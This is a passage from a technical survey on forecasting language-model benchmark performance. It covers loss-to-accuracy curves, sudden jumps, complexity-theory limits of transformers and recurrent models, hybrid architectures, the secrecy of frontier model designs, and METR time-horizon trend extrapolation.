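An error in predicted loss has little effect on the accuracy forecast for a weak model, which is close to guessing, or for a very strong one, which gets nearly everything right. For a model in between, the same error has about 15 times the effect it has for the weak model. The 7B target scored about 82%, where the curve from loss to accuracy is still steep enough for a loss error of 0.02 to shift the forecast by more than 3 points. The forecast was off by 1.2 points, partly because the predicted task loss was within 0.3% of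 the true one.

The curve from loss to accuracy is steeper for another loss that Bhagia and colleagues tried, which takes the wrong answers into account. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to 83% accuracy. For the 13B model, an error of 0.6% in the predicted loss became an error of 2.9% in the predicted score, and on ARC-Challenge an error of 4.7% became 19.5%.

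The small models also provide little information about the top of the curve, because they never reach it. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with a loss of 0 and an accuracy of 100% to prevent poor fits on tasks that the ladder models did badly on.

### The wrong answers count too

A larger model can give the right answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still get the question wrong. Suppose the smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong answer 0.01, while the larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model picks the wrong answer even though it gives the right one twice the probability that the smaller model did.

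In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictability is lost when a model's log-probabilities are converted into benchmark scores. For five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score on each question. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When they divided that answer's probability by the total for all the options, the share fell to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong reduced it further. The Brier score, a smoother measure of how far the probabilities are from the truth, didn't help much.

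The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. But these correlations are for single questions, and a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, so some of the fluctuations cancel out. This is how Bhagia and colleagues could still forecast MMLU, with its 14,042 questions, to within a point. Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for the wrong answers might be possible, which would deal with the problem more directly.

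### Sudden jumps

Forecasting is even harder when the small models can't do the task at all. In the tests above, Bhagia and colleagues scored each possible answer by its probability as a piece of text. Many evaluations instead list the options in the prompt and require a letter as the answer, and small models tend to score near chance on these. The 7B target model also scored near chance until about step 70,000 (roughly 290 billion tokens), when its accuracy began to rise rapidly on every task at once. The 13B model's accuracy began to rise this way around step 20,000, or 170 billion tokens.

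The ladder could not forecast these scores, so Bhagia and colleagues fitted the second step to checkpoints taken from the target models after the jump. This required about half of the 7B model's training and a quarter of the 13B model's. Their MMLU forecasts were then within half a point.

Some jumps in benchmark scores come from the way a test is scored. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and gives credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, scores 0.7^10, or 3%. At 80% it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Accuracy on single tokens could therefore improve steadily while the score appears to jump. Measuring the probability of the right answer, or making enough attempts to detect a very low pass rate, as OpenAI did, can reveal progress before the score rises.

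*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites evidence that some jumps in performance remain after a change of metric. Even when a smoother metric is predictable, the forecaster usually still has to convert the prediction back into the score that people care about.

### How many tasks scale smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho also looked at how performance changed with loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

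The 39% figure slightly understates how much is predictable. Tasks with a sudden improvement count as failures because they don't fit a line, but some would fit an S-shaped curve like the one Bhagia and colleagues used. Fitting that curve is harder with only results from before the jump. Some of the apparent irregularity also depends on the range of models tested. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but showed a clearer trend in another study with a wider range of models.

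Other findings from the two studies are more worrying for a forecaster. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a smooth trend in one study but rose and fell in the other, even though both included models trained on the same public text. The studies differed in details such as the model architecture and the number of answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a question-answering task, models trained on one dataset scored higher at equal loss on web text, but models trained on another scored higher at equal loss on code.

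Badly tuned small models may explain some of this. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was imprecise, and an accurate one required 256. Small models were also much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Few developers tune their small runs this thoroughly, and errors in the predicted loss carry over into any forecast of scores.

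### Whether equal loss means equal ability

The same 2026 paper assumes that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their pretraining data is the same, even if their architectures differ, citing evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. If this is true, architecture predictors would be far more useful, because they would only need to predict loss from architecture, and one curve per dataset would convert that loss into a forecast of capabilities.

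This seems roughly right for many ordinary benchmarks, but two experiments covered earlier are hard to reconcile with it as a general rule. Both kept the training data fixed. Even so, architectures with equal loss had widely different SuperGLUE scores in Tay and colleagues' experiment, and loss barely predicted long-document scores in Bertsch and colleagues' experiment.

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, September 2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model based on OLMo-3-7B. The model predicts the next token as usual, and an added module predicts "concepts", each a learned summary of four tokens. After the first stage of training, on the same 5.73 trillion tokens as OLMo-3-7B, its loss was 0.091 lower than OLMo-3-7B's and its average benchmark score was 2.5 points higher. The lower loss went with better performance on almost every benchmark.

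The second stage's results were less consistent. The new model's loss was 0.027 lower than OLMo-3-7B's on the same data, and its average score was 0.6 points higher. Its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, was 3.3 points higher, but its HumanEval score was 3.7 points lower. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that drop could be noise. Still, the difference in overall loss did not indicate which abilities would improve.

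The Intern-NCP Team also trained three versions of the second stage, V1 to V3, with the same budget but different mixes of data. The final training loss fell from V1 to V3, and most scores fell with it:

| | V1 | V2 | V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | highest | middle | lowest |
| HumanEval | 45.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 43.7 | 41.7 | 37.2 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 61.8 | 59.9 | 57.7 |
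| HellaSwag | 66.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Someone choosing by training loss would have picked the worst version for code and mathematics. The team suspects a mismatch between the training data and the benchmarks. A related explanation is that each version's loss is measured on its own training data, and a mix with more predictable text will have a lower loss whatever the model has learned. The assumption that equal loss means equal ability applies only when the data is the same, so these runs don't refute it. They show that loss can be a very poor guide to ability when the data differs, and two companies' models almost never share their data.

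### Separate losses for separate abilities

An obvious remedy is to measure loss on fixed text that resembles the task. The Intern-NCP Team had a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, write solutions to problems in six domains, and measured the loss of V1 to V3 on them. The loss on programming solutions was 0.733 for V1, 0.750 for V2 and 0.760 for V3, which matches their order on HumanEval. The losses for mathematics, science and logic were also in the right order. This is a weak test because there are only three versions, all ranked the same way, and the team doesn't present it as a calibrated forecast.

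Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, used this idea to forecast scores. Their basic method predicts the overall loss from compute, then the score as a linear function of loss. They fit the line only to checkpoints that beat guessing by at least 5 points. This avoids the range where scores stay flat as loss falls, but the method works only if the small models already show the ability. Across six benchmarks, the forecasts were within 5% of the true score for a 7B model and within 10% for a 13B model. The extrapolation was short, since the largest small model used about a fifth of the 7B model's compute and a tenth of the 13B model's.

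When the share of code in the training data varied, the overall loss stopped being a good guide, perhaps because a lower loss on code can cancel out a higher loss on general text. Chen and colleagues therefore predict a separate loss for each domain:

L = ((G + K)/c0)^a0 × (G/c1)^a1 × (K/c2)^a2

G is the compute spent on general text, K is the compute spent on code, and the other symbols are fitted constants. A small neural network then turns the losses for all the domains into a score. Most forecasts for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on various mixes were within 10%. A forecaster can therefore include data composition as an input before training, but the formula still has no term for architecture.

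A task-specific loss may not be enough to forecast a benchmark score when the architecture changes. After the second stage, NCP-ArchPreview had a higher loss than OLMo-3-7B on the reference solutions to GSM8K (0.381 versus 0.356 bits per byte) but solved more of the problems (83.0% versus 79.7%). A forecaster who knew both losses exactly and used one curve for both models would have ranked them in the wrong order. This may be because a model can solve a problem in its own way without giving the reference solution a high probability.

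### Predicting the whole score curve

NeuNeu, the predictor from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, forecasts the rest of a run from its first 20% without using a fixed formula. It was trained on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 public runs, which cover six model sizes and 24 datasets. Besides past accuracies, it uses the partly trained model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens.

NeuNeu's error was a little over half that of the standard method, which uses an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from loss. Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true loss at each later point in the run, so all of its error came from converting loss to accuracy. NeuNeu also picked the better of two training configurations 77% of the time, compared with about 64% for the curve.

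Hu and colleagues trained one version of their predictor on past accuracies alone and another on past accuracies plus the average loss. The version with the average loss did worse on eight of ten groups of tasks, but the token probabilities reduced the error on all ten, so averaging the losses does seem to remove useful information.

NeuNeu's lead was largest on the unfamiliar Pythia models and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines attention with recurrent layers. On these models, the S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models, even when it was given the true loss. The unfamiliar models also differ from the training runs in data and size, so the test can't isolate the effect of architecture. But even a predictor that forecast an unfamiliar architecture's loss perfectly could produce similar errors if it used a curve fitted to older models to convert that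 loss into a benchmark score.

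## What theory derives from architecture alone

All the forecasts so far rely on results from trained models, even if small or of a different design. A proof about what a network can compute needs no trained models, so it applies to a new architecture as soon as its designers have written down its equations. The best-known proofs concern the ability to repeat part of the input exactly and the ability to keep track of something that changes many times.

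### Copying and the size of memory

A recurrent model, such as the state-space model Mamba, keeps its memory of the text in a state of fixed size. A transformer stores vectors for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that this difference limits how long a random string each kind of model can copy.

For recurrent models, the proof is a counting argument. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state, so each state leads to one output. A model with S possible states can therefore copy at most S strings. A vocabulary of D tokens gives D^L strings of length L, so the model can copy at most a fraction S/D^L of them correctly.

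Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers, or 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂(50,000) = 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 2,050 tokens. Of strings one token longer than that, the model can copy at most one in about 40,000. Adding parameters doesn't raise this limit unless the state grows too.

A two-layer transformer can be built to copy a string by lookup. It finds the earlier place where the last n tokens occurred and outputs the token that came next. It can fail only if the string contains the same n tokens twice. For a random string of L tokens drawn from a vocabulary of D, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/D^n. For 300 random letters and n = 5, the bound is 300²/26^5, or about 0.8%.

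They then trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters and had to copy longer ones. The recurrent models' accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while a transformer with the position encoding from the proof was nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters. Transformers with the widely used rotary encoding did much worse, so a proof that some transformer can copy doesn't mean every transformer will learn to.

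The difference also appears in ordinary language models. Mamba models generally have slightly lower perplexity than Pythia transformers of the same size trained on the same text. But the smallest Pythia model (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion) at finding someone's number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. The theory correctly predicts this result, which a forecast based on loss would have gotten wrong.

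The theory doesn't fully explain the result, though. Jelassi and colleagues note that the large Mamba models may have had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose recurrent layers each hold about 553,000 16-bit numbers. By the same arithmetic, one layer could store more than 560,000 tokens. The counting limit is therefore far looser than the limit trained models run into.

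### Tracking a list of swaps

State tracking means working out the result of a series of changes. Suppose five balls are in a row, in the order ABCDE. Swapping the balls in positions 1 and 3 gives CBADE, and then swapping those in 3 and 5 gives CBEDA. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives EBADC, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to work out the final order. Similar problems come up when a program reassigns its variables.

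An older kind of recurrent network can handle a list of swaps of any length, because it only has to track which of the 120 possible arrangements is current and update that after each swap. A transformer processes the whole list in parallel through a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps, and each doubling of the list adds a round, so a network of fixed depth eventually runs out of layers unless there is a shortcut.

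Whether a shortcut exists is a question in complexity theory. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates check whether at least k of their inputs are on. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes only a few inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed earlier that transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰. Composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as is widely conjectured, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the swap problem for lists of every length.

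Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that the same limit applies to Mamba and its predecessor S4. This is surprising because both are recurrent. Their state h changes with each input x as follows:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

In Mamba, the matrix A_t is diagonal, so it only multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. A fixed-depth circuit can compute these products in parallel, so the recurrence does not make Mamba more powerful than a transformer.

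Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also trained models to compose rearrangements of five objects and recorded how many layers each needed for 90% accuracy. The older kind of recurrent network needed only one layer at every sequence length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, as the theory predicts.

But these models also needed more layers on an easier task that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Either they can't represent the solution or training doesn't find it, and the experiment doesn't show which. Someone relying on the proof would have expected only the first failure.

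The proof also doesn't establish the length at which a given model will fail. If each round of pairing took two layers, a 60-layer network could in principle combine about a billion swaps.

### Changing the recurrence

The limit on state-space models disappears if A_t depends on the input and isn't diagonal. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal built a model like this, and it learned the task with one layer.

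DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, does this more cheaply. It computes a vector k of length 1 from each token and multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues proposed letting β go up to 2. For a state with two numbers, a and b, and k = (1, −1)/√2, this makes a large difference:

- With β = 1, the update turns (a, b) into ((a+b)/2, (a+b)/2), which loses the information about which number was which.
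- With β = 2, it turns (a, b) into (b, a), which is a swap.

The larger range allows the matrix to have a negative eigenvalue. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) summarizes a result showing that without one, a linear recurrent network with finite precision can't tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Whether the model can track swaps therefore depends on a factor of 2 in one equation, which an encoding that lists only sizes and layer types would omit.

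*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ranks several recurrent designs by the hardest problems they can solve. Mamba is at the bottom, DeltaNet and the similar RWKV-7 are higher, and nonlinear recurrent networks are at the top. The ranking assumes that several complexity classes differ, which the paper calls a long-standing open question.

In the experiments, models trained on problems of size up to 100 were tested on sizes up to 300. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network learned to multiply long series of matrices, while transformers and Mamba did much worse. When the task was to follow a path through a graph, every design did well up to size 100, but only the nonlinear network stayed accurate on larger graphs, so the theoretical difference appeared only on inputs longer than those in training.

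The more powerful nonlinear networks are harder to run in parallel, which would slow down training on long texts. For a text of 64,000 tokens, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues give a circuit depth of about 16 for the easily parallel designs and about 256 for nonlinear ones.

### Writing out the steps

The limits on transformers apply to a model that has to answer immediately. A model that writes intermediate steps can read them back, so it can do more computation in sequence. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing T steps raises the number of sequential computations from the depth of the network to T. For the list of swaps, the model can write down the new arrangement after each swap, so each step requires at most one swap.

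What a transformer can solve depends partly on how many steps it writes out before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that adding steps helps little if their number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. A number that grows in proportion to the input helps with sequential problems, and a polynomial number is enough for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In August 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* confirmed that essentially all the known results placing transformers in TC⁰ are for models that don't write out steps. We can therefore infer little from the swap result about what a modern reasoning model can do, and even less if the model can run code.

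A model can still be unreliable on problems it can solve in principle. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found that frontier reasoning models did well on simple kinds of state tracking but fell to chance on two harder kinds once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Fixed-depth circuits can solve one of these two kinds, so the TC⁰ limit doesn't explain the failure on that kind, even for a model that writes no intermediate steps.

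Seemingly minor details of the written steps can also matter. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), accuracy fell when the steps left out part of the current state. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) first tested small models on swaps between five unlabeled boxes, and the models got almost no steps right. It then switched to four labeled boxes so that the test would measure state tracking instead of the ability to follow a format.

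The proofs also can't distinguish a weak model from a strong one of the same type. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 dropped sharply after only two updates, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed fairly accurate after more updates. Both are transformers of fixed depth, so the theory sets the same upper limit on what they can compute.

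### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine attention layers, which are good at recall, with recurrent layers, which can be good at state tracking. Merrill, Li and colleagues prove that the combination can do things neither can do alone. Their example program stores a list of bits and five variables that each point to a position in it. The program swaps the variables many times, then reads the bit that the first one points to. Under the usual assumption, a transformer can't track the swaps. A recurrent network can't store a long enough list, but a hybrid can both store the list and track the swaps.

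Merrill, Li and colleagues trained small models on this task, and the hybrid was essentially perfect at every length they tested. When they removed the negative eigenvalues, its accuracy at 128 swaps fell to 57% (chance is 50%). On state tracking alone, the same change reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to 36%.

The same change made almost no difference in ordinary language modeling. On a set of benchmarks, the hybrid with about a billion parameters scored 0.669 bits per byte when it had negative eigenvalues and 0.667 when it did not (lower is better). Merrill, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, two open-weight hybrids, use versions of the recurrent layer without the change.

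They also trained Olmo Hybrid, which closely follows Olmo 3 7B but has recurrent layers in place of its sliding-window layers. It reached the same MMLU accuracy as Olmo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens. Its other results don't follow the theory very closely:

| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Code, after a second stage of training | 32.1 | 32.9 |
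| MMLU-Pro, after the second stage | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Long-context test (RULER) at 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), after post-training | 20.4 | 10.2 |

Running code is the paper's main example of what hybrids should be better at, but the gain on code was small and came only after the second stage. The gain on MMLU-Pro's exam questions was much larger, although they have no obvious connection to tracking swaps. Merrill, Li and colleagues think the weak mathematics result may be due to post-training data designed for Olmo 3 and to numerical problems when running the hybrid, neither of which a proof about the architecture can account for.

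The theory is better at predicting what each kind of layer does. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested trained hybrids by erasing either the attention memory or the recurrent state after they had processed a text. The models couldn't look things up in the recurrent state, so retrieval depended on attention.

### Using these results in a predictor

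To connect their proofs to ordinary loss, Merrill, Li and colleagues assume that predicting text involves many separate small tasks, and that an architecture can't express a share ε of them. A model can still approximate those tasks, but it has to see T′ relevant tokens to learn each one instead of T. If it eventually does equally well on both kinds of task, the data coefficient B in the Chinchilla formula is proportional to:

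(1 − ε) × T^β + ε × T′^β

With β fixed at 0.22, Merrill, Li and colleagues fitted B at 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. If the hybrid can express every task, the formula matches this gap when the transformer can't express 20% of tasks and needs 10 times as much data for each. It matches equally well if the transformer can't express 8% and needs 100 times as much. The theory gives no way to calculate ε or T′ from a design, so it can offer an explanation for a measured difference in scaling but can't predict its size. The researchers also warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

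A learned predictor could use simpler facts from the proofs as inputs, such as the size of the state in bits, whether memory grows with the text, whether the recurrence can swap values, and how many steps the model may write before answering. Neither NCPL nor the regressions across released models include any of these. The closest match is probably Bertsch and colleagues' count of four design features, one of which is whether most layers can look back only a limited distance.

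The choice of training target would matter as much as the inputs. A predictor trained on average loss would probably learn to ignore negative eigenvalues, since removing them changed the billion-parameter hybrid's score by only 0.002 bits per byte. To predict their effect on tracking swaps, it would need training results from tasks that depend on them.

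## Forecasting frontier models from their design

Only someone who knows a model's state size or recurrence type can use a predictor that takes them as inputs. The developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) knows these details before training starts, but people outside the company often don't know them even after the release.

### What each forecaster can put into an encoding

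| Input | Developer, before training | Outsider, before release of a closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers, widths, attention type, experts | Known | Usually secret |
| Parameter count and training tokens | Planned | Usually secret, sometimes estimated |
| Data mix, optimizer and settings | Planned | Usually secret |
| Small runs of the same design | Available | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Partly planned | Rough hints at most |
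| Tools and computation per answer | Partly planned | Mostly unknown |
| Scores of earlier models | All of them | Released models only |
| Release date | Planned | Guessed |

The developer can fill in every field that NCPL takes as input and many more, while the outsider can fill in little besides the last two rows. Someone forecasting the next model in an open-weight family is better off, because the configuration files of earlier models are public and a new generation often resembles the last.

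Developers have been publishing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies were most secretive about training data and training compute. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The most relevant scores here are for basic information about the model, a category that includes size, components and architecture. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero in it, according to Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

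Safety reports don't supply the missing information. Google's safety report on its latest large model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), runs to more than 90 pages. It gives about one page to model training, in a chapter on safety measures, and most of the rest covers misuse, loss of control and alignment.

Outsiders therefore use substitutes for the missing inputs. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, groups open-weight models by parameter count for comparison, but groups closed models by price. Its page on Google's model, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, lists a context window of a million tokens, the types of input and output, and a price, but no parameter count. Price is a poor substitute for size because a company can change it without changing the model. Google launched Argon at a 50% discount, so its price will double when the promotion ends.

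Predicting benchmark scores from estimates of training compute can also be partly circular, because some of those estimates are based on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, some developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. For language models, Epoch estimated the missing values from benchmark scores, which is reasonable for a list of large models.

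### Five and a half powers of ten

Training a model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to process it and another four to compute the gradients. The largest models Zhang and colleagues tested NCPL on had 1.2 billion parameters, and the longest training runs used 193 billion tokens. If the largest model had the longest run, its training took 6 × 1.2 × 10^9 × 1.93 × 10^11, or about 1.4 × 10^21 operations.

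The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. That is 360,000 times as much compute, or 5.6 powers of ten. Other forecasts in this field have covered shorter distances:

| Forecast | Compute of target, relative to largest run used for fitting | Powers of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCPL's own tests | up to 10 | 1.0 |
| Noisy quadratic formula for loss | up to 1,000 | 3.0 |
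| Llama 3 405B, benchmark accuracy | 3,800 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4, loss | at least 10,000 | 4.0 |
| NCPL applied to a run like Grok 4 | about 3.6 million | 6.6 |

The gap in the last row is one power of ten larger than 5.6 because it is measured from the runs NCPL was trained on, which were about a tenth the size of the largest test run. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which widens the gap by 0.7 powers of ten a year.

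OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 shows that a long extrapolation can work. But OpenAI trained the small models itself and could prepare them for the forecast, while NCPL would have to extrapolate further, from runs that other people trained. Those runs cover only two choices of pretraining data.

Loss forecasts also need to be more accurate for frontier models, because an error that hardly matters for tuning a small model could hide a large part of several years' progress. With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla itself, from 2022, and 1.86 for a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 42 trillion tokens, which would take 5 × 10^26 operations. The predicted gain from scale is therefore about 0.11. NCPL's average error on its larger test models was around 0.02, a fifth of that gain. Real frontier models have also improved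 through better data and methods, so 0.11 isn't the whole difference between them and Chinchilla.

### One network, several levels of capability

Even a perfect loss forecast would describe only the pretrained network. Suppose a developer makes two products from one base model, and they score 30% and 70% on a benchmark. A predictor whose only input is the base network's encoding must predict the same score for both, so its mean absolute error will be at least 20 percentage points. More training examples or a more detailed description of the layers won't lower that minimum, because the two inputs would still be identical.

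Reinforcement learning can produce such a difference, and its effects are uneven. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared models on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model's strengths seem to depend partly on which tasks its developer could grade automatically, and a description of its attention heads or layer widths doesn't include that information.

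A model's score also depends on how much computation it uses per answer. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. With 20 attempts and a test program that recognizes a correct solution, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, without any change to its weights. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the true gain would usually be smaller.

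Frontier models can reach the same score with very different amounts of inference. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each at its highest reasoning setting, both score 53 on an index of ten evaluations, but Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra used 27,000. A forecaster who knew both architectures would still have needed to know their reasoning settings.

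What a model can do also depends on how people specify and divide up the work. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in February 2026. But she notes that agents had by then written a browser and a C compiler, imperfectly, from very precise specifications. These projects would take a person weeks or months, and she puts agents' horizon on such tasks at more than 100 hours.

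Cotra also considers the possibility that long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks. If so, a manager model could assign pieces to other models, and agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any length. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. If it works even partly, though, changing the software around a model (often called scaffolding) could extend what the model can do without changing its weights.

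A predictor could take some of these things as inputs:

- the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the kinds of task it covers
- the number of tokens and attempts allowed per answer
- the tools available, especially ones that can check an answer
- the scores of a smaller model with the same post-training

The last is probably the most useful because it captures the effect of the whole recipe without anyone having to describe it, which is also why Sloth works with a single small sibling. Using the first three would require training records in which they vary, and the public logs behind NCPL cover only pretraining. Zhao and colleagues' larger collection includes reinforcement learning runs, but their trained forecaster did badly on them.

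### Extrapolating from the release date

Most public forecasts of frontier models ignore design and extend a trend, usually the trend in METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed people on software and research tasks and found that the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

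The estimated pace has changed since then, partly because models improved faster and partly because METR changed its tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its task set and recalculated the doubling time since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published a new estimate:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
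| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019, published March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024, updated tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| Published November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The second and third rows cover the same period, but changing the tasks was enough to raise the estimated increase from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

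As a forecast, the first row would have been too low by a factor of about 4.5. Starting from 50 minutes in March 2025 and doubling every seven months gives about six hours by November 2026, whereas Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours for public models. They used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so the factor is approximate, but the direction of the error is clear enough.

In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not change the growth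 rate, but it would make it harder to forecast whether the next model can complete a 20-hour task.

The other reanalysis gives less support for the slope. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, instead of assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in the early trend may have come from crossing this flat stretch. The curve is close to straight elsewhere, which better supports extrapolating from today's longer horizons.

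A trend in release dates also forecasts the frontier as a whole, and it produces the same forecast for every developer's next model. This seriously limits its use to an outsider asking about one unreleased system.

### How some forecasts turned out

Greenblatt wrote in the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025. Developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and starting larger training runs, and if both worked well, models might have reached an eight-hour time horizon by August. These arguments come closer than most to forecasting from a training plan. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, about 3.5 times shorter than eight hours (*tdko's Shortform*, tdo, 2025). Progress was faster than the historical rate, but Greenblatt saw no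 very large jump despite the increases in reinforcement learning and model size. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour figure is right, the frontier passed eight hours about half a year later.

A reply in tdo's thread checks *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, against scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and the forecast was 85% by the end of that summer. The best model had reached 75%, so the top score had risen about half as much as forecast.

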